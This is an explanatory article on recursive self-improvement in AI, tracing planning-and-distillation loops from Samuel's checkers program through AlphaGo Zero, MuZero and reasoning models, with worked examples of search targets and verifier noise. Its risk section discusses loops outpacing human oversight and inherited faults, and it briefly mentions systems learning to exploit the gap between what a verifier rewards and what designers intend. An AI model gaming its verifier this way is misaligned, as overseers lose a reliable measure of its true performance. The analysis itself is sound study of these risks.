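# Recursive self-improvement in learning systems and the role of planning speed

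## What recursive self-improvement means

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps build a better AI system, which then does better work on the next one. The idea is about sixty years old and was purely theoretical for most of that time. By late 2026, companies were pursuing it openly. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) names one startup, Recursive, that works almost entirely on it.

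Planning is one way to create such a loop. A system that searches or reasons at length often finds a better answer than it would give at once. If its developers train it on those better answers, it can give them immediately the next time. It may also plan better after this training, in which case the process can repeat. Some researchers argue that faster planning would make the gains compound.

### A chess player's version of the loop

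Suppose a club player loses a fast game and goes home to study it. With seconds left in the game, she had played a move that came to mind. The equivalent in an AI system is a policy network, a neural network that proposes actions or answers without search. She had also felt that her position was slightly worse than her opponent's. The equivalent of that feeling is a value network, which estimates how good a situation is.

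At home she sets up the position again and spends an hour on it. She tries a move, works out the likely reply and her answer to it, and continues until she reaches a position she has not yet examined. She judges that position, then goes back and tries another line. A planner is a procedure that spends computation like this, comparing possible actions before choosing one. A playout is one pass from the current position to a new one. A rollout is one attempt at a task, or one imagined run of a plan, from start to end. Her planning speed is how much analysis of a given quality she completes in the hour.

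If the analysis finds a better move than the one she played, that move becomes her training target, the answer she will try to reproduce whenever the position comes up. Target quality is the size of the gap between the target and her first thought, and if there is no gap, she has nothing to learn. She drills the position until the better move comes to mind in a second. Machine-learning researchers call this step distillation, which means training a network to immediately give the answers that a slower process or a larger model found.

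She also needs a way to tell whether the new move is better. If the line ends in checkmate, the rules settle it. If it ends in a position that looks good to her, she is relying on the same judgment she is trying to improve. The verifier is whatever determines whether an answer is right or better, and it may be the rules of a game, a proof checker, a set of software tests or another model.

A month later, the same hour of analysis takes her further because she starts from better candidate moves and judges the end of each line more accurately. She could also give her notebooks to a pupil, who would start from where she left off. AI developers do something similar when they train a new model, called a successor, partly on material an older model produced. A self-improvement loop is a repeated cycle in which a system produces training material and then the system or a successor trains on it.

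### Three things under one name

The word "self-improvement" covers processes that differ a good deal in what they could lead to.

A system can improve its answer during a task without improving itself. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a language model writes a draft, criticizes it and revises it. The model is unchanged when the task ends, even if the draft is much better and is saved. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, hold that what matters here is what gets updated, not where the criticism comes from.

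A system can also train on its own output. In a method called STaR, a language model writes out chains of reasoning, a filter keeps the useful ones, and the model trains on those. The gain now stays in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The chess player's drill is another example. But the recipe may be identical in every round, and a fixed recipe can produce gains for a while and then stop. Wen (2026) argues in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement.

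Recursion in the strict sense requires a system that becomes better at improving itself. Liu and colleagues write one round of improvement as

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates, selects and applies changes. In ordinary self-training, X gets better from round to round and I stays put. In recursive self-improvement, I is among the things that change. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) draws the line in the same place, between agents that a fixed updater modifies and agents whose updater is itself open to revision. So does a review of robotics, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026).

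The chess player's method of study never changes, but each round still improves part of the improver, because she uses her intuition in her analysis and her analysis produces the next round of targets. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. By that test, a loop of planning and training is recursive in part. The step that proposes new answers gets better, while the rules for checking them and learning from them stay fixed. A player who worked out a better method of study would be a clearer case of recursion. Much of the argument about planning speed depends on how much the planner improves with each round, which only measurement can settle.

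### From checkers to the intelligence explosion

Arthur Samuel built a loop of this sort at IBM in the 1950s. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes his program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces. It then worked backwards to the best move, assuming the opponent would also choose well.

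The program learned in two ways. In rote learning, it stored positions from its games together with the scores that look-ahead had given them. Suppose it always looked three moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one move. If a later search ended on a stored position, that position's score already reflected three moves of look-ahead, so the new score reflected six. The program stored the new score too, and later games could extend the look-ahead further. Looking up a score was also faster than computing it, and the program could use the time saved to search deeper. With about 53,000 stored positions, it played openings very well and recognized most won and lost endings far in advance, but its middle game had not improved much. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that a significantly better middle game would require at least twenty times as many positions.

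The other method changed the weights. The program compared the score it had given a position without looking ahead with the score that look-ahead produced one turn later, then adjusted the weights to narrow the gap, using the look-ahead score as the training target. One copy of the program, Alpha, adjusted its weights as it played against another, Beta, which kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. Samuel observed that a perfect scoring system of this kind would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game every time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that self-play, learned evaluation and tree search, which modern game programs combine, were all present in the 1950s.

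*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel's follow-up paper, reported that the weight-adjusting method learned quickly but soon reached a plateau. The program could only choose and reweight features from a list that people had written, and Samuel had found no effective way for it to generate new ones. Its pruning techniques, which skip lines of play that are not worth exploring, also came from people rather than from the learning loop. Pruning greatly increased planning speed. By Samuel's figures, the standard technique could, in the ideal case, let the program look ten moves ahead in about five minutes, where a full search would have needed more than 1,000 hours. Samuel had been improving the program's pruning, and a footnote about this work comes close to the strict definition of recursion. He remarked that a human was doing the learning there, and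 that nobody had yet devised a practical way to give the task to the computer.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument assumes a machine that already surpasses people at every intellectual activity. It also gives no rate of improvement, so it does not rule out a series in which each design is only slightly better than the last and takes longer to find. Good thought that people would never need to invent anything else after the first such machine, as long as it was docile enough to explain how they could control it.

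Later writers defined the recursive part more strictly. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the strict definition to Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on "seed AI" in the 2000s, which concerned self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve rather than its skill at a task. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from the same decade, is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. A recent descendant, the Darwin Gödel Machine, replaces the proof with empirical tests of each change. Samuel's line of work continued separately, and methods such as Expert Iteration (2017) used neural networks in place of his weighted sums.

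Conitzer gives a small example of what AI systems could do in November 2026. As an ordinary user, he asked one to train as large a language model from scratch as its environment allowed. It did so from a single request with no real detail on how to proceed. When he asked for improvements, it tried many, with some success. The resulting model was still poor and far weaker than the system that made it. The test shows that an AI system could carry out the steps of AI development, but not that it could produce a more capable successor.

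### How the 2026 surveys divide the field

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026) is the broadest survey of current research, covering 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. It classifies them along two axes, one of which is what the system improves.

| What improves | What the system does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Its behavior in use | Revises answers, adapts to a query, or edits its own prompts, tools and memory | 393 |
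| Its weights, through training | Generates data or rewards and trains on them | 340 |
| Its evaluator | Strengthens the judges, tests and rubrics that define "better" | 318 |
| The research process | Proposes hypotheses, runs experiments, discovers algorithms | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the proportions partly reflect their choice of search terms, so the table is a better guide to the kinds of work than to the exact share of each.

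The other axis is how involved humans are. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite evaluates the changes, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the surveyed papers fall in the middle category. They study what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, which is improvement against a fixed external standard, such as winning under the rules of chess. Chen and colleagues find very little open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which a system would also modify the standard or the process by which it improves.

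Humans' role is harder to define than the grid suggests. Conitzer joined a working group on when recursive self-improvement might be acceptable, and the group soon found that it had to define the term. AI speeding up most of the work while people still perform some steps already seems to describe the present. If people only supply hardware and approve proposals, they may end up approving proposals they no longer understand because the AI argues that the proposals are safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the loop can run through a whole research organization of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, not just one program rewriting itself, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. An increase in AI's share of the labor is not enough to show that this is happening.

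The term is still used loosely. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) counts any process in which a system helps modify itself, keeps the changes, and uses the revised system for later work and further improvement. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) notes that developers of software agents now apply the term to loops that edit prompts, tools or memory without changing the underlying model. A paper with "recursive self-improvement" in its title may therefore describe something fairly modest. On the stricter sense of the term, Wen's September survey concludes that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies do not establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

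### Why it bears on catastrophic risk

There are two main worries about recursive self-improvement. The first is that a loop that runs much faster than people can evaluate its results leaves them little time to notice a problem and stop it. Conitzer thinks it may be hard to keep humans involved even if the AI tries to help them, because of the pace or because the judgments become too complex. The second is that when a system helps to select the data, tests or code behind its successor, its faults can carry over. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) examines how selection and inheritance can sustain or amplify such faults. Chen and colleagues describe a self-confirming loop, in which a system's own biased judgments determine what it learns next, and report that researchers have already observed it at small scale. These risks don't make a catastrophe certain. The process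 could stall and leave somewhat better AI of a familiar kind, or it could produce systems that act in the physical world on their own, perhaps in ways people cannot follow. Conitzer complains that nobody has a clear framework for saying which to expect.

Evidence on the question comes from theory, controlled experiments, and the records of AI companies. Theory can identify the quantities that matter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole AI research system in terms of how strongly better AI raises research productivity, how quickly further progress gets harder, and how long a gain takes to feed back. Such a model can't be used to forecast anything until those quantities are measured. Controlled experiments can supply some of the measurements. A researcher can give two systems the same budget, let only one keep what it has learned about improving, and compare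 the results. Most of these experiments are small, and many use games or other tasks with unusually good verifiers. Company records cover the systems of most concern at full scale, but outsiders see only what the companies publish, and there is seldom a comparison group to show how fast the work would have gone without the AI.

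## How planning produces better training targets

The methods for running the chess player's loop on a machine come mostly from work on board games, where a program can try moves freely and the rules determine who won.

### Expert Iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, gave the loop one of its simplest forms. They call the planner the expert and the policy network the apprentice. The expert is a tree search that uses the apprentice for guidance. Their algorithm, Expert Iteration, has these steps:

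1. Start with a policy network, which may be untrained. This is the first apprentice.
2. Attach the apprentice to the tree search. The combination is the first expert.
3. Begin a round, which consists of steps 4 to 7.
4. Have the current apprentice play games against itself without searching, and collect positions from them.
5. Run the expert on each position and record its answer as the training target.
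6. Train a new apprentice to give the expert's answers immediately.
7. Attach the new apprentice to the search, which makes a new expert, and return to step 3.

The positions in step 4 come from the apprentice because it plays quickly and will need good answers in the kinds of positions its own play leads to. Step 7 makes the loop partly recursive. Without it, the apprentice would imitate a fixed teacher and could do little more than match it.

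Progress in each round depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, and on how much of that gap training closes. The gap, or target quality, limits how much the apprentice can improve in one round, however well training goes.

Step 5 takes most of the computing time, since the search is orders of magnitude slower than the network evaluations during training. The work divides easily among many machines because each position needs its own search. Anthony and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the examples from earlier rounds. It needs fewer new searches per round, so the apprentice and the expert can improve more often.

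Step 5 can record either the move the expert would play or the share of the search that each move received. Suppose the search examined one move 5,100 times and another 4,900 times. A single-move target treats the second move as no better than a blunder, whereas recording shares of 0.51 and 0.49 penalizes the network only slightly for confusing the two good moves. Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets in the board game Hex. The two networks predicted the search's preferred move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games. Shares are also useful inside a loop because the next search will use the network's evaluation of every move, including those the current expert rejects.

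### Monte Carlo tree search

The usual expert is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and mostly explores the promising ones. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the version in AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without human games. In AlphaGo Zero, a single network serves as both the policy network and the value network. Given a position, it outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of who will win.

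For every move in the tree, the search stores the network's probability P (the "prior"), the number of playouts n that have gone through the move, and the average value Q of the positions those playouts reached. Each playout begins at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here N is the total number of earlier playouts through the position and c is a constant. Researchers call this rule PUCT. Its first term rewards moves that have turned out well so far. The second rewards moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has not yet examined much, and it shrinks as a move's own playout count rises. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the full formula for a later program, where c grows slowly with N. With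 the paper's settings, c is about 1.26 after 100 playouts and 1.29 after 800, so treating it as a constant makes little difference.

When a playout reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the search adds it and runs the network on it once. It then updates the averages and counts of every move that led to that position. In training, AlphaGo Zero did this 1,600 times for each move it played, taking about 0.4 seconds per move.

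The visit counts become the policy target:

π(a) ∝ n(a)^(1/τ)

With the temperature τ at 1, the target is each move's share of the visits. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences. Counts are safer than average values because a move examined once may have a high average by luck. If the average stays high as the search continues, PUCT keeps returning to the move and its count rises; otherwise, PUCT visits other moves instead.

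The value target z is the result of the game, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The rules of the game determine this result, not the network's evaluation, so z gives the training loop an external check. z is still a noisy signal for any single position, since a player can lose from a winning position fifty moves later.

Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce a loss that combines the two targets:

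loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

The first term penalizes a wrong forecast of the result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities p match the search's shares π. The third discourages large weights, which helps keep the network from memorizing its examples. The next search then uses the improved probabilities to narrow the choice of moves and the improved forecasts to evaluate the end of each line more reliably.

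### An example with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and their values are fixed and known to the search.

| | Move A | Move B | Move C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Network's prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Visits, first 100 playouts | 32 | 66 | 2 |
| Visits, next 100 playouts, after training | 14 | 86 | 0 |

The network prefers A, but B is better. To find the visits, note that PUCT always picks the move with the highest score, and that each visit lowers that move's score relative to the others. Over many playouts the scores therefore become nearly equal. Take c = 1.1 and N = 100, so that c√N = 11, and call the common score s. Then for each move

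1 + n = 11P / (s − Q)

The three values of 1 + n must add up to 103, so s must be about 0.649. The visit counts are then about 32, 66 and 2. Running the rule one playout at a time gives 32, 65 and 3 instead, because visits must be whole numbers.

If the network learns the shares 0.32, 0.66 and 0.02 exactly, they become the priors for the next search, and the same calculation gives shares of about 0.14, 0.86 and 0. The average value of a move drawn from the network's probabilities rises from 0.48 at the start to 0.546 after one round and 0.579 after two, out of a maximum of 0.60. The second gain is half the first because there is less left to correct.

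Training between searches raises the average value. One search of 200 playouts from the original priors would divide them about 50, 146 and 4, for an average value of 0.557. Two searches of 100 playouts with training in between reach 0.579, though this comparison ignores the computation used for training. A much longer search of 10,000 playouts, without training, would also raise the average value, to about 0.593.

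A real search re-estimates Q with every playout, so extra visits to B might reveal a strong reply that lowers B's value and sends the search back to A. In a real loop, the value network also changes between rounds. The example leaves out both changes to show only how visits move probability toward moves that look better.

Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) described that effect more exactly in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*. They showed that the visit shares follow the distribution that maximizes expected value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that this distribution is the one that makes all the scores equal, which is the shortcut used above. The penalty's weight falls as playouts accumulate, so the visit shares stay close to the network's prior in a short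 search but can move far from it in a long one.

### The policy improvement theorem

The general result behind these methods is the policy improvement theorem. Take an old policy π and a new policy π′. Let V(s) be the average result from position s when π chooses every move, and let Q(s,a) be the average result of making move a and then returning to π. Suppose that at every position

Σ π′(a|s) Q(s,a) ≥ Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) = V(s)

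Then π′ does at least as well as π from every position. If the inequality is strict somewhere, π′ does better from at least one position.

By the inequality, using π′ for one move and π for the rest of the game is no worse than using π throughout. Using π′ for two moves is no worse than using it for one, because the inequality also holds at the second position. Repeating this argument for each later move shows that using π′ for the whole game is no worse than using π.

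The theorem requires exact values of Q for the old policy, and the inequality must hold at every position. In a training loop, the network must also reproduce π′ faithfully. Actual loops only approximate these conditions, because the search examines a tiny fraction of possible positions, its values come partly from a network, and the trained network does not match its targets perfectly.

*Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) addresses the limited coverage by considering a system that can change its policy only at some positions. Planning several moves ahead within that set, using the old policy's values at the edges of the set, gives a policy at least as good as the one from comparing single moves by their old values. It may still fall short of the best possible policy for the set when play can leave the set and come back. This is a theoretical reason to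 expect deeper planning to give better targets, as long as the model and the values are accurate.

Errors in the values are harder to deal with. If every estimate of Q is within ε of the truth, a policy that looks no worse may be worse by up to 2ε per move, because the search may overestimate the new choice by ε and underestimate the old one by ε. In the worst case, these losses add up to 2εT over a game of T moves. Even a small average error per position can therefore lead to a large total loss in a long game.

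The three-move example shows how a loop can learn a mistake. Suppose B is really worth 0.40 but the search keeps estimating it at 0.60. The visits are the same as before, but the true average value now falls from 0.42 to 0.414 after one round and 0.407 after two. More playouts would make the result worse if they repeated the same error. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) states that search improves the policy as long as its value estimates are accurate enough under the current policy. Game results can correct the error, because a network that keeps choosing B will lose more often than it predicted.

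Oren and colleagues propose moving the policy less where the estimates are less certain. Their update is

π′(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(A(a) / η(a)), with η(a) = β(τ² + σ²(a)) / τ²

A(a) is the estimated advantage of a move over the policy's average. σ²(a) is the variance of the error in that estimate, τ² is the assumed spread of the true advantages, and β controls how closely the update stays to the old policy. (This τ is not the temperature used earlier.) If the error variance equals the spread of true advantages, the estimate counts for half as much as it would with no error. In training on a small Go board, the rule gained about 108 Elo points over the standard update, and 277 when the network also predicted a value for each move. But the derivation assumes that errors average zero and are independent across moves. A value network that consistently overrates one kind of position violates that assumption,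 and discounting uncertain estimates does not remove a bias they share.

### Planning with few playouts

A search can fail even with perfect values if it has too few playouts to examine the important moves. A full-size Go board offers up to 362 choices, counting the pass. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which three moves have priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values 0, 0 and 1, and the search has two playouts. Choosing a move at random according to the priors gives an average value of 0.2. Examining the two most likely moves and picking the better one gives 0.

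Visit-count training makes this worse. In the version of PUCT that Danihelka and colleagues analyze, the two playouts go to the first two moves, so the target is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A network that learned this target exactly would give the winning move zero probability. The second term of PUCT would then be zero for that move, and nothing would lead later searches to try it. AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor for several games, mixes random noise into the priors at the start of each training search. The noise can lead the search to try neglected moves, but it can also spoil a good policy, so it doesn't guarantee improvement.

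The Gumbel method replaces these heuristics with a procedure that does have a guarantee. It gives each move a random number g, drawn from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and adds it to the logarithm of the move's prior. The move with the highest total is an exact random draw from the network's policy. The moves with the n highest totals are a sample of n different moves, and the search examines those. It then selects the one with the highest

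g(a) + log P(a) + f(Q(a))

where f is any function that increases with Q. The random numbers are the same ones as before. The move that the network would have played without search is always in the sample, and the final choice can differ from it only by having at least as high a value. This holds for every draw, so it also holds on average, provided that the values are correct. In the counterexample, the winning move is in the sample about 49% of the time. If f gives enough weight to value, the expected result rises from 0.2 to about 0.49.

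When there are more playouts than sampled moves, the method uses sequential halving. Given 200 playouts and 16 moves, it runs four phases of about 50 playouts each. In each phase, it divides the playouts equally among the remaining moves, then drops the worse half. The last two moves each get about 25 playouts in the final phase, compared with about three per move in the first.

*MiniZero* (2023) explains that visit counts are unsuitable training targets when the search samples only a few moves. Danihelka and colleagues use the estimated values instead. A move that the search examined keeps its estimate, and every other move gets the policy's average value. The training target then shifts probability from moves that proved worse than average to those that proved better. If the values are right, the resulting policy is no worse than the old one. With this method, a program learned small-board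 Go using two playouts per move, whereas the earlier method failed with 16 or fewer.

The training target can give most of its probability to a move the search has never examined. In the counterexample, suppose the search examines only the two moves worth 0, and the policy's average value is known to be 0.2. The remaining move must then be worth more, so with the recommended settings for f the target gives it almost all the probability. That happens to be right here because the average is exact, but a target that is useful for training may still be a poor guide to play. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that acting on such a policy could be catastrophic where one bad move ends the game, so it restricts play to moves the search has visited. Danihelka's method also plays only examined moves.

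### Planning with a learned model

AlphaGo Zero needs the rules of Go to work out where each move leads. Most practical problems have no such simulator. MuZero, the program that Schrittwieser and colleagues describe, learns a substitute. It has three parts:

- A representation function, s⁰ = h(observations), turns what the program has observed into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- A dynamics function, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
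- A prediction function, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state.

The tree search works as before, except that it moves between hidden states instead of board positions. In training, the program applies g to five consecutive actions from a recorded game. It trains the predicted policies to match the search's visit shares, the values to match later results, and the rewards to match those it received. A hidden state only has to support the predictions that planning uses, so it doesn't need to look like the board or contain enough information to redraw it.

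In Liu and colleagues' terms, more of the improver changes from round to round in MuZero than in AlphaGo Zero, because MuZero learns a model of the game while AlphaGo Zero uses a fixed simulator. Training can improve this model as well as the policy and value estimates, but it can also introduce errors into the model. MuZero uses the real environment to check which moves are legal only at the start of a search. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network must have learned that nothing further changes. Real games still correct the model, but only for the sequences of moves that the program plays.

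For long video games, MuZero's value target is the sum of the rewards from the next ten steps, with later ones counting slightly less, plus the search's estimate of the rewards after that. Learning is faster this way than if each target had to wait for the end of the game, though part of the target comes from the system being trained.

Targets also become outdated as the network improves, because a game recorded early in training stores visit counts from a search that used a weaker network. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searches stored positions again with the latest network, which may produce better policies than the original search. It uses these new policies as the policy target in 80% of training updates. It also samples each recorded position about 20 times as often as the standard version and gives the value target less weight to avoid overfitting. Re-planning lets the program use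 more computation in place of new experience, but it can't change the recorded rewards or show what an untried action would have done in the real environment.

Planning uses most of the computing power in these systems. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues used 1,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games by search and 16 to train the network.

### When noise stops improvement

Games have exact rules, but many other tasks don't, so a self-improvement loop may have to rely on a flawed judge. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) describes both cases by dividing a round into a generator that produces attempts, a verifier that scores them, and an updater that changes the system's weights according to the scores. In AlphaZero, the generator is self-play with search, the verifier is the game's result and the search's policies, and the updater is training on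 the loss.

The verifier must therefore distinguish between attempts. If it gives every attempt the same score, training equally reinforces everything the system already does, so the expected update is zero and any change is random drift.

Chojecki writes the actual update as

ĝ = ρg* + noise from generation + noise from verification + bias

where g* is the direction that would raise true performance fastest. The alignment coefficient ρ measures how well the verifier's scores agree with the true goal. Generation noise comes from the limited sample of attempts, and verification noise from random errors in scoring. Assuming that the bias is negligible and the noise terms are unrelated, Chojecki derives a "variance inequality". Expected performance rises if

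ρ > (ηL/2) · (ρ² + 1/SNR(G) + 1/SNR(V))

The step size η is how far each update moves the weights. L is a bound on how sharply the performance surface curves, and a sharper curve makes overshooting more likely. The generator (G) and the verifier (V) each have a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the squared length of g* divided by the variance of that noise.

If ρ = 1, L = 1, and both sources of noise are ten times as strong as the signal, so that each SNR is 0.1, the inequality holds for any step size below 2/21, or about 0.095. At a step size of 0.2 it fails, and noise can wipe out the expected gain. A perfect verifier would raise the limit only to 2/11, or about 0.18, because the generator's noise would remain. Chojecki advises practitioners to strengthen the verifier rather than the generator. Both kinds of noise enter the inequality in the same way, so this advice depends on a separate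 practical claim that verification is usually easier to improve.

The inequality is a sufficient condition, so a loop that violates it may still improve. Chojecki also proves that a small enough step satisfies it whenever ρ is positive. Under these assumptions, random noise therefore slows a loop's improvement without permanently limiting it. Smaller steps or larger batches of attempts can compensate for the noise, but they require more computation for the same progress.

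Poor alignment is more damaging. With the same noise, reducing ρ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the formula's largest guaranteed gain per step by a factor of about 95. If ρ is zero, no step size guarantees a gain, and if ρ is negative, training on the verifier's scores makes true performance worse. Chojecki suggests that ρ tends to fall during training because the system learns to exploit the difference between what the verifier rewards and what its designers want. The paper assumes a simple formula for this decline and does not measure it.

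Averaging several judges reduces verification noise in proportion to their number if their errors are independent, but it does not reduce errors they share, such as the biases behind a self-confirming loop. Chojecki describes this danger for a model that scores its own work, but the inequality assumes that bias is negligible.

Even AlphaZero does not fit the account exactly, because its policy targets can be wrong. Chojecki treats its verification noise as essentially zero, since the rules determine the winner from the final position, but this applies only to the result of a finished game. The policy target for a mid-game move comes from visit counts, which depend on the value network's estimates, and a single result is weak evidence of whether that move was good. Results correct such errors only gradually, over many games.

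## The argument that faster planning speeds up the loop

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. The writer Gwern Branwen thought most discussions of o1 overlooked its main use. In a January 2025 online comment quoted by Willison (2025), Branwen argued that a model like o1 is valuable largely because its developers can use it to produce training data for its successor, rather than because they can offer it to users.

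Reasoning models plan differently from AlphaGo Zero. *o1 a technical primer* explains that o1 uses no explicit search algorithm. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and it became better at searching implicitly within its chain of thought. The planning speed of such a model is the amount of useful reasoning it completes per hour or per unit of computation.

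### Branwen's argument

A model that reasons at length sometimes reaches an answer that it would almost never give immediately. Its developers can cut the dead ends from the successful attempt and train the next model on the clean solution. Branwen also relied on a point often made by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, that even a fairly short search can match the performance of a network hundreds or thousands of times larger. If so, search lets developers train on data of a quality they would otherwise wait years to get.

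Longer search cannot replace this training. Branwen compared search to a stimulant, which raises the score immediately but soon stops helping. The evidence that the gains flatten came from Andy Jones's measurements of board-game programs. A computer can examine more chess positions per second than a grandmaster, and if that were enough, programmers would have solved chess in the 1960s. The hard part is examining the right positions, because the number of continuations grows exponentially. Once the gains flatten, further progress needs a better network to guide the search, which can be trained on the data the search has already produced.

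On this account, a company would spend most of its computing power on search, because the training itself needs much less. Users would get small models distilled from the results. If a model costs 1,000 times too much to offer today, the company can keep it private, train a successor on its answers, and repeat until the cost is acceptable. Outsiders might never see the models in between. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the consequences for oversight in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Companies could make their best models much more capable without anyone outside knowing, and the eventual release would be a more abrupt shock.

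Branwen was inferring all this from outside the company. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI later explained that o3, a successor to o1, had generated training data for GPT-5, so at least one step of this kind took place. One step doesn't show that the loop keeps going, and Branwen himself did not expect OpenAI to reach human-level general AI soon. He thought the method would probably plateau in fields without a reliable way to check answers.

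### Where the feedback comes from

Another participant in the discussion pressed that last point. Every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, but there is no comparable test of whether a book summary is good or a proof written in ordinary English is correct. Without such a check, a model might think for a long time and end up with a worse answer than its first guess.

One reply was that the final answer to a mathematics problem is easy to check, and that a second model can score the steps in between. The objector answered that someone must already know the right answer to check a model's answer, and that a model scoring the steps can teach only what it already knows, so the loop needs outside feedback at some point. The objector suspected that o1's training depended on questions and answers written by people. If so, people would have to keep writing harder ones, and if the Riemann hypothesis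 were far harder than anything they could write, this kind of training would never enable a model to solve it.

The example is now out of date. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof checkers. The checkers needed a precise statement of the theorem, but nobody had to know the proof beforehand. The objector was therefore right that a check must come from outside the model, but wrong to assume that it must come from people who can already solve the problem. The proof doesn't show how much of Claude's ability came from training on earlier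 models' solutions.

Branwen replied that a check can be too strict for the stage a model has reached. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 reaches the right final answer. If the developers accept only complete formal proofs, they may get no usable attempts, and the loop never starts. He suggested accepting any route to the right answer at first, then going back to the easiest problems with stricter standards. But he agreed with much of the objection. AlphaZero cannot cheat the rules of Go, whereas a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true without showing that it is worth proving.

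Others replied that checking is usually easier than solving. For instance, a simulator of a physical process is hard to build but easy to test against the process. *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, an earlier essay, sketches a training method based on this difference. One model judges outcomes, such as whether a code change fixes a bug, and its judgments are used to train a second model to estimate how much each reasoning step contributed. The model that generates the steps is then trained to propose ones that the second model rates highly. Some checks are still slow, however, and a biologist who needs months to test one prediction gains little from receiving hundreds a day.

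### Three uses of a faster planner

If developers have a planner ten times faster than the old one, they can produce more training targets per hour, search longer for each target, or finish each round sooner. These uses share the same speed-up. For example, producing twice as many targets, with 2.5 times as much search for each, in half the planning time uses all of it, because 2 × 2.5 × 2 = 10.

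A faster planner can produce more targets per hour, which lets the network learn from a wider range of positions or problems and make fewer mistakes when it generalizes. The extra targets don't raise target quality. In the three-move example, a million searches of the same length would teach the network the same shares as one. Developers can get the same benefit without a faster planner by running more machines in parallel.

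*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual method as running the search for a fixed number of playouts. If that number stays the same, a faster planner produces the same training target sooner. The target improves only if the developers use some of the time saved to run more playouts.

With ten playouts, the three-move search splits its visits about 5, 5 and 0, so the target gives moves A and B equal weight even though A is worth 0.45 and B is worth 0.60. With 100 playouts, the split is about 32, 66 and 2. A network that learned these targets exactly would raise its average value from 0.48 to 0.525 with ten playouts and to 0.546 with 100. Ten times as much search therefore increases the gain by only about half.

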